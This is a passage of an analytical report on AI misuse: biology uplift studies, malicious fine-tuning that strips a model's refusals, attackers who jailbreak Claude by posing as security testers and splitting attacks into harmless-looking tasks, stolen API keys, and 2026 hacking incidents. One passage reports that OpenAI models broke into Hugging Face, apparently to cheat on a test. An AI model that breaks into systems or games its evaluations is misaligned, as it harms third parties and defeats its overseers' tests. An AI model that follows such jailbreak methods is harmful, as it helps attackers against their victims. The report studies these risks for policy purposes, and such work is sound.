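The tests also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer provide any information about what new models can do. Models' recent gains were concentrated in the hard tasks, which experts think matter most for real-world risk.

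Open-weight models from 2025 did poorly on at least one practical test, which involves spotting mistakes that would ruin an experiment. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of 25% for gpt-oss-120b and between 12% and 18% for three other open-weight models. Newer ones seem much better, though the evidence is informal. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) put one legitimate question about preparing medical samples to several models and had an expert grade the reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, while the newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. One question and one grader aren't enough to rank the models, but the result makes it doubtful that open-weight models still trail far behind on ordinary research questions.

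### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do, a process they call malicious fine-tuning:

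1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general ability did not suffer.
2. They trained it further on biology questions, with a web browser to look things up. For one set of exercises, they had o3 plant mistakes in published laboratory instructions for the model to find.

The released model scored zero on a test about planning biological attacks because it refused every question. The retrained model beat the expert score of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. The retrained model was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that.

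The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. Other open-weight models already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI did not retrain those models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already get from them.

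Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available in downloadable models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisory group decided even the retrained model fell short of "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

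This is a much better design than testing a model as released, because attackers can modify the model. But it still measures only how well the model answers questions, and no novices took part. OpenAI was also evaluating a product it wanted to release, although the outside tests partly address that concern.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in the comparison with existing models. If each release adds only a little risk to the last, a series of acceptable releases can still lead to an unacceptable level of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning.

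Gpt-oss is also 16 months old. OpenAI was already treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months in biology, as they do on most general tests, they would have matched ChatGPT Agent between November 2025 and May 2026. This estimate is inferred from general ability, and OpenAI applied its label partly as a precaution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Testing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would now be more informative than testing gpt-oss.

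### Randomized trials with novices

Two trials published in February 2026 measured uplift directly, and their results look contradictory. In one, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked at computers on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outperformed experts, and the models' safeguards did not prevent this.

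*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the other trial, which the research group Active Site ran in a laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of producing a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best closed models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

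The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The trial had too few successes to show much about how models affect completion of the core sequence. The 95% interval for their effect runs from a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at these completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

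The smaller measures mostly favored the group with models, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, though there may have been none. A fourfold effect like the one found at the computer looks unlikely for those models and those people. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

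The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they worked alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, limits that a determined group would not accept.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations and found a cause for the laboratory result other than the need for hands-on skill, which many readers had concluded protects society from the knowledge in models. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several options.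 Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempts, and 12 of those succeeded.

Among people who started with the right plan, the success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 41% probably overstates how well others would do with the same plan, because people who planned well may also have been better with their hands. Even with the right plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Bad advice and lack of manual skill were both barriers, but bad advice explains much of the failure that had looked like lack of skill.

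Models now give better advice than they did in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. The models in the trial are now at least 15 months old. GPT-5 was among the newest the participants had, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scored slightly above it on Epoch AI's general index.

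A trial like this can easily be out of date by the time its results are published. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, almost eight months after the laboratory work began. Open-weight models usually lag behind closed models by about that long, so they may already match the closed models tested when the results come out.

Researchers still disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill limits biological misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills, so inexperience is a weak protection. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells. But success fell off quickly when a task required several such skills. If beginners can learn the basics from videos, that is more a reason to worry about biology in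 general than about AI.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training could benefit more, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. After testing new OpenAI models in 2026, SecureBio remained concerned that the models might help experts do sophisticated planning. Neither trial measured how much a trained biologist with bad intentions would gain.

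In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Similar forecasters overestimated the trial's success rates, so the figure is a considered guess. It still illustrates that even a large laboratory effect need not raise the risk in proportion.

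### Safeguards on newer open-weight models

Most evidence on the open-weight models of 2026 concerns whether they will answer sensitive biological questions, which is easier to test than whether the answers help. In July, CAISI put such questions to GLM-5.2. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted as a safeguard failure.

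SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, covers more models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which covers 52 models, the most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Models could be this cautious and still answer most harmless prompts, since even the lowest scorer on those answered 75% of them.

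The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in August. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI did see some refusals, probably because it asked pointed questions, while SaferAI set tasks. GLM-5.2 showed a similar split between questions and tasks in hacking, where it refused openly malicious questions but helped to build exploits.

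Refusals can stop a casual user, but not someone who retrains the model or downloads a retrained copy. The important measurement is the model's capability after such retraining, which is harder to find for biology than for hacking. The UK AISI / CAISI evaluation of Kimi K3, for example, covered only hacking.

### What this means for a pause

The case against a pause is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, mainly because a head start of a few months helps defenders so little. If preparing for a biological threat takes five years and open-weight models trail the frontier by six months, then in the round-number model used earlier, attackers have each new capability for 54 months before defenders are ready. A pause could raise that to 60 months at most. A long pause would enlarge the defenders' backlog only if open-weight developers kept advancing at more than nine-tenths of their normal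 speed.

Developers without a stronger model to copy would probably find it harder to improve their models in biology than in hacking. They can score millions of hacking attempts automatically, but not millions of laboratory experiments, so progress should be slower. Planning tasks are an exception. OpenAI's exercises with planted mistakes needed no laboratory, and choosing materials, where so many of Active Site's novices failed, would also be easy to score.

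In biology, the strength of the attackers' models also matters more than the gap between attackers' and defenders' models. A defender with an equally good model can patch a software flaw that the attacker's model has found, but can't do anything comparable for a population already exposed to a pathogen. Limiting which models people can download therefore matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, and a pause does limit this if developers behind the frontier mainly copy the leaders.

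The critics are still right that a pause doesn't recall models already released. If the open-weight models of late 2026 already give novices large uplift, which the 2025 trial can't rule out, pausing frontier development would come too late to prevent it. A pause would delay only the treatments that require a stronger model to discover, and any stage of development that such a model could shorten. The AI-designed coronavirus vaccine mostly just needs testing in people, which is slow.

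## What companies and governments report about misuse

Evidence of what attackers do in practice comes mainly from threat intelligence reports, in which AI developers and security companies describe misuse they have found. Most of the detailed cases involve closed models, because their developers can see how customers use them.

### How investigators build a case

AI developers often start investigating when automated monitoring flags an account or an outsider sends a tip. They then try to link the account to a known group. In one case in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. In another, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel.

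Security companies start from victims' computers and whatever attack tools they can recover. Google both runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular tool for managing servers. The exploit bypassed the tool's second login check, but an attacker still needed a valid password. Google inferred with high confidence that AI had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code had a textbook layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It does not think the model was Gemini. Traces like these can show that an attacker used AI, but rarely which model, so the criminals could have used an open-weight model or another company's closed one.

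OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers can use different models for different stages of an operation, so each developer may see only part of it. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. Such cases are good evidence that a kind of attack happens, but not of how often it does.

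Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that about two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. Google, however, finds that attackers most often use models for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary customers do. Banned accounts probably overrepresent malware, because a request for malware is easier to recognize as malicious than a question about who works in a company's finance department.

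The companies have commercial interests too. On the day it released its latest findings in November 2026, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security service. Outsiders can check some claims more easily than others. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists internet addresses and domains that attackers used, so other security teams can search their own records for them, but its best-known earlier report, from November 2025, lists none.

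### State-linked operations on closed models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The campaign targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their software also split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

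Claude then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the start of an attack or the choice of data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. This figure measures labor, not success or uplift. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, and the operators had to check Claude's results because some of the passwords it reported did not work. The group was well resourced and relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, so it could presumably have broken into some of these targets without AI, though more slowly.

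The September 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main hacking cases include criminals and an activist as well as suspected spies:

| Actor | Main work done with Claude | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Phishing, rebuilding malware, sorting stolen data | More than 20 organizations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe |
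| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searching security products for flaws, scanning foreign government networks | About 50 organizations targeted |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Finding exposed passwords and keys, stealing data | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Writing exploits, building a searchable database of stolen personal records | Access to at least 14 of 42 political and related targets |
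| Russian-speaking criminal group | Stealing AI companies' access keys | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |

In some of these cases, it is hard to tell state actors from private ones. Anthropic identified two members of the Chinese-speaking group as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company. The group scanned foreign governments, but its hands-on break-ins were all inside China. Its automated search for flaws in network equipment found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month, a rate that would once have suggested a large professional team.

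Most of the attacks used familiar methods, including stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing. This weakens the claim that defenders need a stronger model than the attackers', because a company can cancel a stolen key or patch a device without one. The Russian-speaking group is a harder case because its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until it went undetected. Defenders who write each new detection rule by hand would struggle to keep up. Better AI could plausibly help them, even if it were no better than the group's.

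Microsoft had described another part of the same operation in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers redirected hotel Wi-Fi users to pages that offered malware. Microsoft's account supports the description of the method, but it can't be used to confirm how much Claude contributed.

All the hacking cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. Restricted access and stronger safeguards may well be the reason, but Mythos had existed publicly for only the last five months of the period. The cases also show how much attackers could do with models below the frontier, and a pause that began in the summer of 2026 would not have taken away any of the tools they used.

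Attackers use other developers' models in similar ways. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and test exploits for them. Another group told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine the software inside routers.

### Influence operations

States also use closed models for propaganda. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation that ran a supposed research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior. Some of what OpenAI learned therefore came from the operators' claims of success, which they had reason to exaggerate to a superior.

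OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how widely such campaigns spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. But Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the center's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. The operation's reach is therefore a poor measure of what ChatGPT added.

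The Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Anthropic's nine influence cases generally had less effect. Most of their content drew little or no genuine engagement, and the widest audiences came through state radio and television, which governments had long before AI.

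### Signs of open-weight models in use

Developers have no record of how people use downloaded models, so investigators have to look for signs of that use in malware, on attackers' servers or in criminal forums.

Malware that contacts a model while running gives the clearest evidence of misuse. In mid-2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found a program called LAMEHUG, which the Russian state group APT28 had used against Ukrainian government agencies. According to the security site SnailSploit, the program sent prompts to Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompts went through Hugging Face's online service, so the company could still have blocked them. An attacker who used a local copy of Qwen to write the malware in advance would have left investigators no such connection to find.

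Malware can query a closed model during an attack just as easily as an open one. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and uses the answer to decide where to tap. Google responded by disabling the attacker's assets.

Google found better evidence of local use in November 2026, when it examined an attack system it calls exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent as a system that watches widely used software for security fixes, works backward from each fix to an exploit, and launches the exploit automatically.

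The system combines frontier models with locally hosted ones. Google believes the system carried out the first cyberattack with no person involved at any stage of the break-in. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The link to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code, which anyone could have planted, and Google has not named a group or a state. It is also hard to tell what the local models contributed. They may have handled routine work while a frontier model wrote the exploits, or they may have handled requests that a closed model would refuse.

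These cases, along with the hacking system that Chinese hackers used against Taiwanese government websites, establish that attackers use open-weight models, but they are too few to show how common this is. Criminal use is especially hard to document, and much of the evidence is only discussion. Soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Some had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. An analyst at the security company Halcyon told Axios that criminals could now build tools they had previously bought from one another, such as models made for fraud. That forecast is reasonable, but the forum posts don't show that anyone has used the model in an attack.

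The use of an open-source attack framework also doesn't show that an attacker used an open-weight model, because such frameworks can run on closed models. PentAGI is a free framework that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack. Otto reports that Google saw PentAGI and a similar framework, CAIRN, in activity against an American aerospace organization and targets across Asia. Two of the groups in Anthropic's September report used tools of this kind alongside Claude, a closed model.

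Some attackers who now use closed models could probably switch to open ones. Lawfare describes a low-skill attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and left the technical work to them. It argues that Qwen 3.6, running locally, could now provide the same level of automation. AISI's tests give some support to the general point, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 on the simulated corporate network. However, the tests did not include Qwen 3.6, and an unskilled attacker would still have to set it up.

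The imbalance in the public record could therefore be very misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers carried out 100 operations with closed models and 100 with open-weight ones. If investigators caught half of the closed-model operations but could identify the model in only 5% of the open-weight operations, the record would show 50 closed-model cases and five open-weight ones. A fall in reported misuse during a pause would also be hard to interpret, because attackers might have stopped or might have moved to models that nobody monitors.

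### Do serious attackers avoid closed models?

Up to the summer of 2026, some attackers relied heavily on monitored models, which does not fit Saxe's claim that they are unlikely to do so. The Russian-speaking espionage group used AI at every stage of its operations, and Anthropic found its activity on Claude. Others went to considerable trouble to keep using closed models. Google found China-linked groups with tools that automatically register premium accounts, cancel them to avoid paying, and pool accounts from several AI companies.

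Attackers also steal access to closed models. Companies that build on these models connect to them with secret keys, and anyone who copies a key can send requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Stolen keys get around account bans until someone notices, because the misuse is mixed with a real customer's traffic. The activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

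Underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Demand may have grown, or better enforcement may have made working accounts scarcer. Either way, some buyers still paid for access to closed models even though they could download open-weight ones for free.

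But these records can't show what share of serious attackers use closed models, because a skilled hacker who never uses Claude won't appear in Anthropic's data. The effort attackers put into disguise also supports part of Saxe's reasoning, since it shows that they spend time and money evading monitoring. They would have less reason to do so once an open-weight model could do the same job. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, at the very end of the period Anthropic's report covers, so any large move toward it would not appear there. Exploit_agent's use of both kinds of model suggests that attackers need not choose one.

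This affects the case against a pause. In the round-number model used earlier, defenders get a six-month head start. But if attackers can fool a closed model's safeguards or steal a customer's key, they may wait only days or weeks to use a model on general sale. Defenders would then have a much shorter head start, so they would lose less in a pause. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos, which is a restricted model, so Mythos may have given defenders a real head start, and a pause would deny them the next model of that kind.

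### How quickly attackers adopt new tools

In Anthropic's investigations, highly automated hacking spread from a state group to a lone activist in six to eight months. In June 2025, Anthropic found an attacker who used Claude heavily but still directed each operation. In the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that September, people approved only the main steps. By the spring of 2026, the activist was managing teams of AI agents. Anthropic now finds the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigates.

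Google's dates suggest a similar pace, although they come from different evidence. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described attackers moving from using AI for productivity to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. The February 2026 edition still emphasized faster research, deception and malware development. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had built with AI, and in November it reported the fully automated attack. These are the dates of the reports, so the attackers must have started earlier.

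Attackers try new tools much faster than they master them. Forum users were discussing GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. On October 21, 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios in June that attackers' skill with AI had not caught up with their wish to use it on a large scale.

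TeamPCP, a skilled criminal group, used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). The group has also published some of its malware, which Google expects others to imitate.

Saxe's view that AI has mostly improved existing tactics drew on work by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. By July 2026, that work pointed to gains mainly in deception and in research on targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had likewise found attackers adding AI to established ways of working. The later reports also describe familiar tactics, such as phishing and the use of stolen passwords, but they make the improvement look more serious because one person can now run dozens of attacks at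 once.

Misuse would probably keep growing for some time after a pause began, even if attackers got no better models. Part of the spread since 2025 must be due to stronger models, and a pause would slow that part. But attackers would still have PentAGI, similar frameworks and one another's published malware, and they would have more time to learn to use the models they already had.

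## What happened when hacking ability spread in 2026

Between April and November 2026, strong hacking ability spread from a closed model that only selected defenders could use to a model that anyone could download. This period is the closest available test of how much a head start helps defenders. It doesn't directly test a pause, because the frontier kept advancing, with Anthropic alone releasing two new models in June.

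| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it only to the defenders in Project Glasswing |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards on security work |
| June 12 | The US Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turns both off |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2's weights |
| July 1 | Access to Fable 5 starts to return |
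| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a test |
| Late August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3's weights |
| October 21 | Researchers disclose two serious flaws in the web language PHP |
| October 29 | Hackers steal $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance |
| November 13 | The FBI warns about Artex, a free framework for AI-run attacks |

GLM-5.3 was the first downloadable model to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, so Glasswing's first members had a head start of about 20 weeks. That is within the 12 to 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues estimated would be best for this step in capability.

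Some writers thought the head start ended in June. Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 performed in the same range as Mythos at finding flaws. The main independent evidence was a Semgrep test on one type of flaw, which lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code scored 32% to 37%. The test did not include Mythos, and CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.6 at hacking.

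### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation took part in Project Glasswing, whose first partners make software that much of the internet relies on. Later members came from more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

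The figures for open-source software are more complete and less encouraging. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws this serious, and they had fixed 75, or 14%. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 confirmed fixes out of 1,596 reports, or 6%.

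In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic says that many reports were recent, that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers were so overloaded that several had asked it to slow down. Together these explanations could account for the low number, but outsiders can't check them without the data.

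Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that it is, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

The May count came about 14 weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, so maintainers fixed at least 75 flaws in time. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, even if there is no fix. If Anthropic followed that convention, the deadline for the last of the 530 fell around August 20, roughly a week before the weights appeared, and maintainers had probably fixed most of them by then. But more than 4,000 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious were still unchecked in May, and maintainers didn't yet know about them.

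Businesses patched their own code much faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Opus 4.7 was below the frontier, so defenders could have continued this work during a pause.

By May, checking and fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. A better model would have helped mainly if it could take over some of the checking and patching, because finding more flaws alone would have added to the backlog.

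### The Commerce Department's order

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic turned the models off for all customers to make sure it complied. Sivesind reports that the government cited a technique for getting around the safeguards, and that Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

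On June 26 the department allowed about 100 vetted American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The shutdown therefore lasted about two weeks for the vetted organizations and about 19 days for the public.

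Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days into the shutdown, which made the order easy to criticize. Sivesind quotes Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, as saying the restrictions denied American defenders the tools they needed while adversaries kept theirs. Varadarajan doesn't name a breach or an unfixed flaw that resulted. The harm was probably small, because defenders already knew of more flaws than they could fix and the order applied only to the two newest models.

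The order was also harsher than most proposed pauses in one respect, because it took away models people were already using. A pause on building stronger models would have left Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's engineers used GLM-5.2 instead of a closed model to analyze the attack and trace unusual activity, because the safeguards on closed models could not distinguish the victim from the attacker.

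Accounts differ on how much GLM-5.2 achieved. Wei (2026) is headlined *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, and CEPA says the model defused the danger. But in the article itself, Wei describes the model providing analysis and support to the people responding. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, says more cautiously that the model helped to fend off the attack.

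Even on the cautious account, the defenders got useful help from a model weaker than at least one of the models the attackers used. Investigating an intrusion mostly means reading many records, which a model can do well even if it can't build the exploits it is looking for. The case is also hard for critics of a pause to use as an example, because the attack came from a developer testing a frontier model.

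### Black October

On October 22, someone on X listed ten security incidents from the previous 48 hours, and people soon began calling the month "Black October". Several of the incidents involved serious flaws in widely used software.

*‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) describes one of the most significant cases, a pair of decade-old flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Researchers found them with the help of AI models and disclosed them on October 21. European governments took websites offline the same day. On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and gave civilian federal agencies until October 29 to fix them.

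Attackers may have known about the flaws before the public did. According to Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem*, Amazon's decoy systems recorded attempts to exploit them from October 17. After the disclosure, one attacker combined them with a Linux flaw and took over 24 firewalls and a management server. The disclosure seems to have attracted many more attackers, but keeping the flaws secret would not have protected everyone.

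The two flaws were also still there more than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this suggests that both sides are still near the start of the curve, where each finds flaws the other has missed and more searching helps attackers.

Some of the month's other emergencies had little to do with AI attacks. An Indian company had made the mistake of issuing security certificates with keys so weak that anyone could work them out. VMware's maker published a critical warning about several flaws but knew of no attacks that used them.

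Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026) compares monthly figures for 2025 and 2026 and finds an exceptional number of disclosed flaws but an unexceptional number that attackers were using. The July figures were similar. Microsoft's update that month covered 622 flaws, two of which attackers had already used, according to Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (2026). Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, so a record month can be partly good news.

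But the Grams IT comparison can't rule out a rise in attacks. It appeared on October 24, before CISA had confirmed the attacks on PHP. It also relies on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which counts each flaw once, however many companies attackers use it against. Attacks that use stolen passwords don't add to the list. In one October campaign, a group that Microsoft links to China used Artex and a backup service's credentials to try to enter more than 2,250 organizations' Microsoft accounts. The security company Huntress found at least 162 break-ins among its own customers.

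### Breaches and losses

Better evidence on attacks came at the end of November, when Reuters published a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance companies. Most reported large increases in October, often of 30% to 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026).

| Company | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks three times the level of a year earlier |
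| Cisco | Incidents more than double the 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Incidents flat on a year earlier, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Flat on a year earlier |

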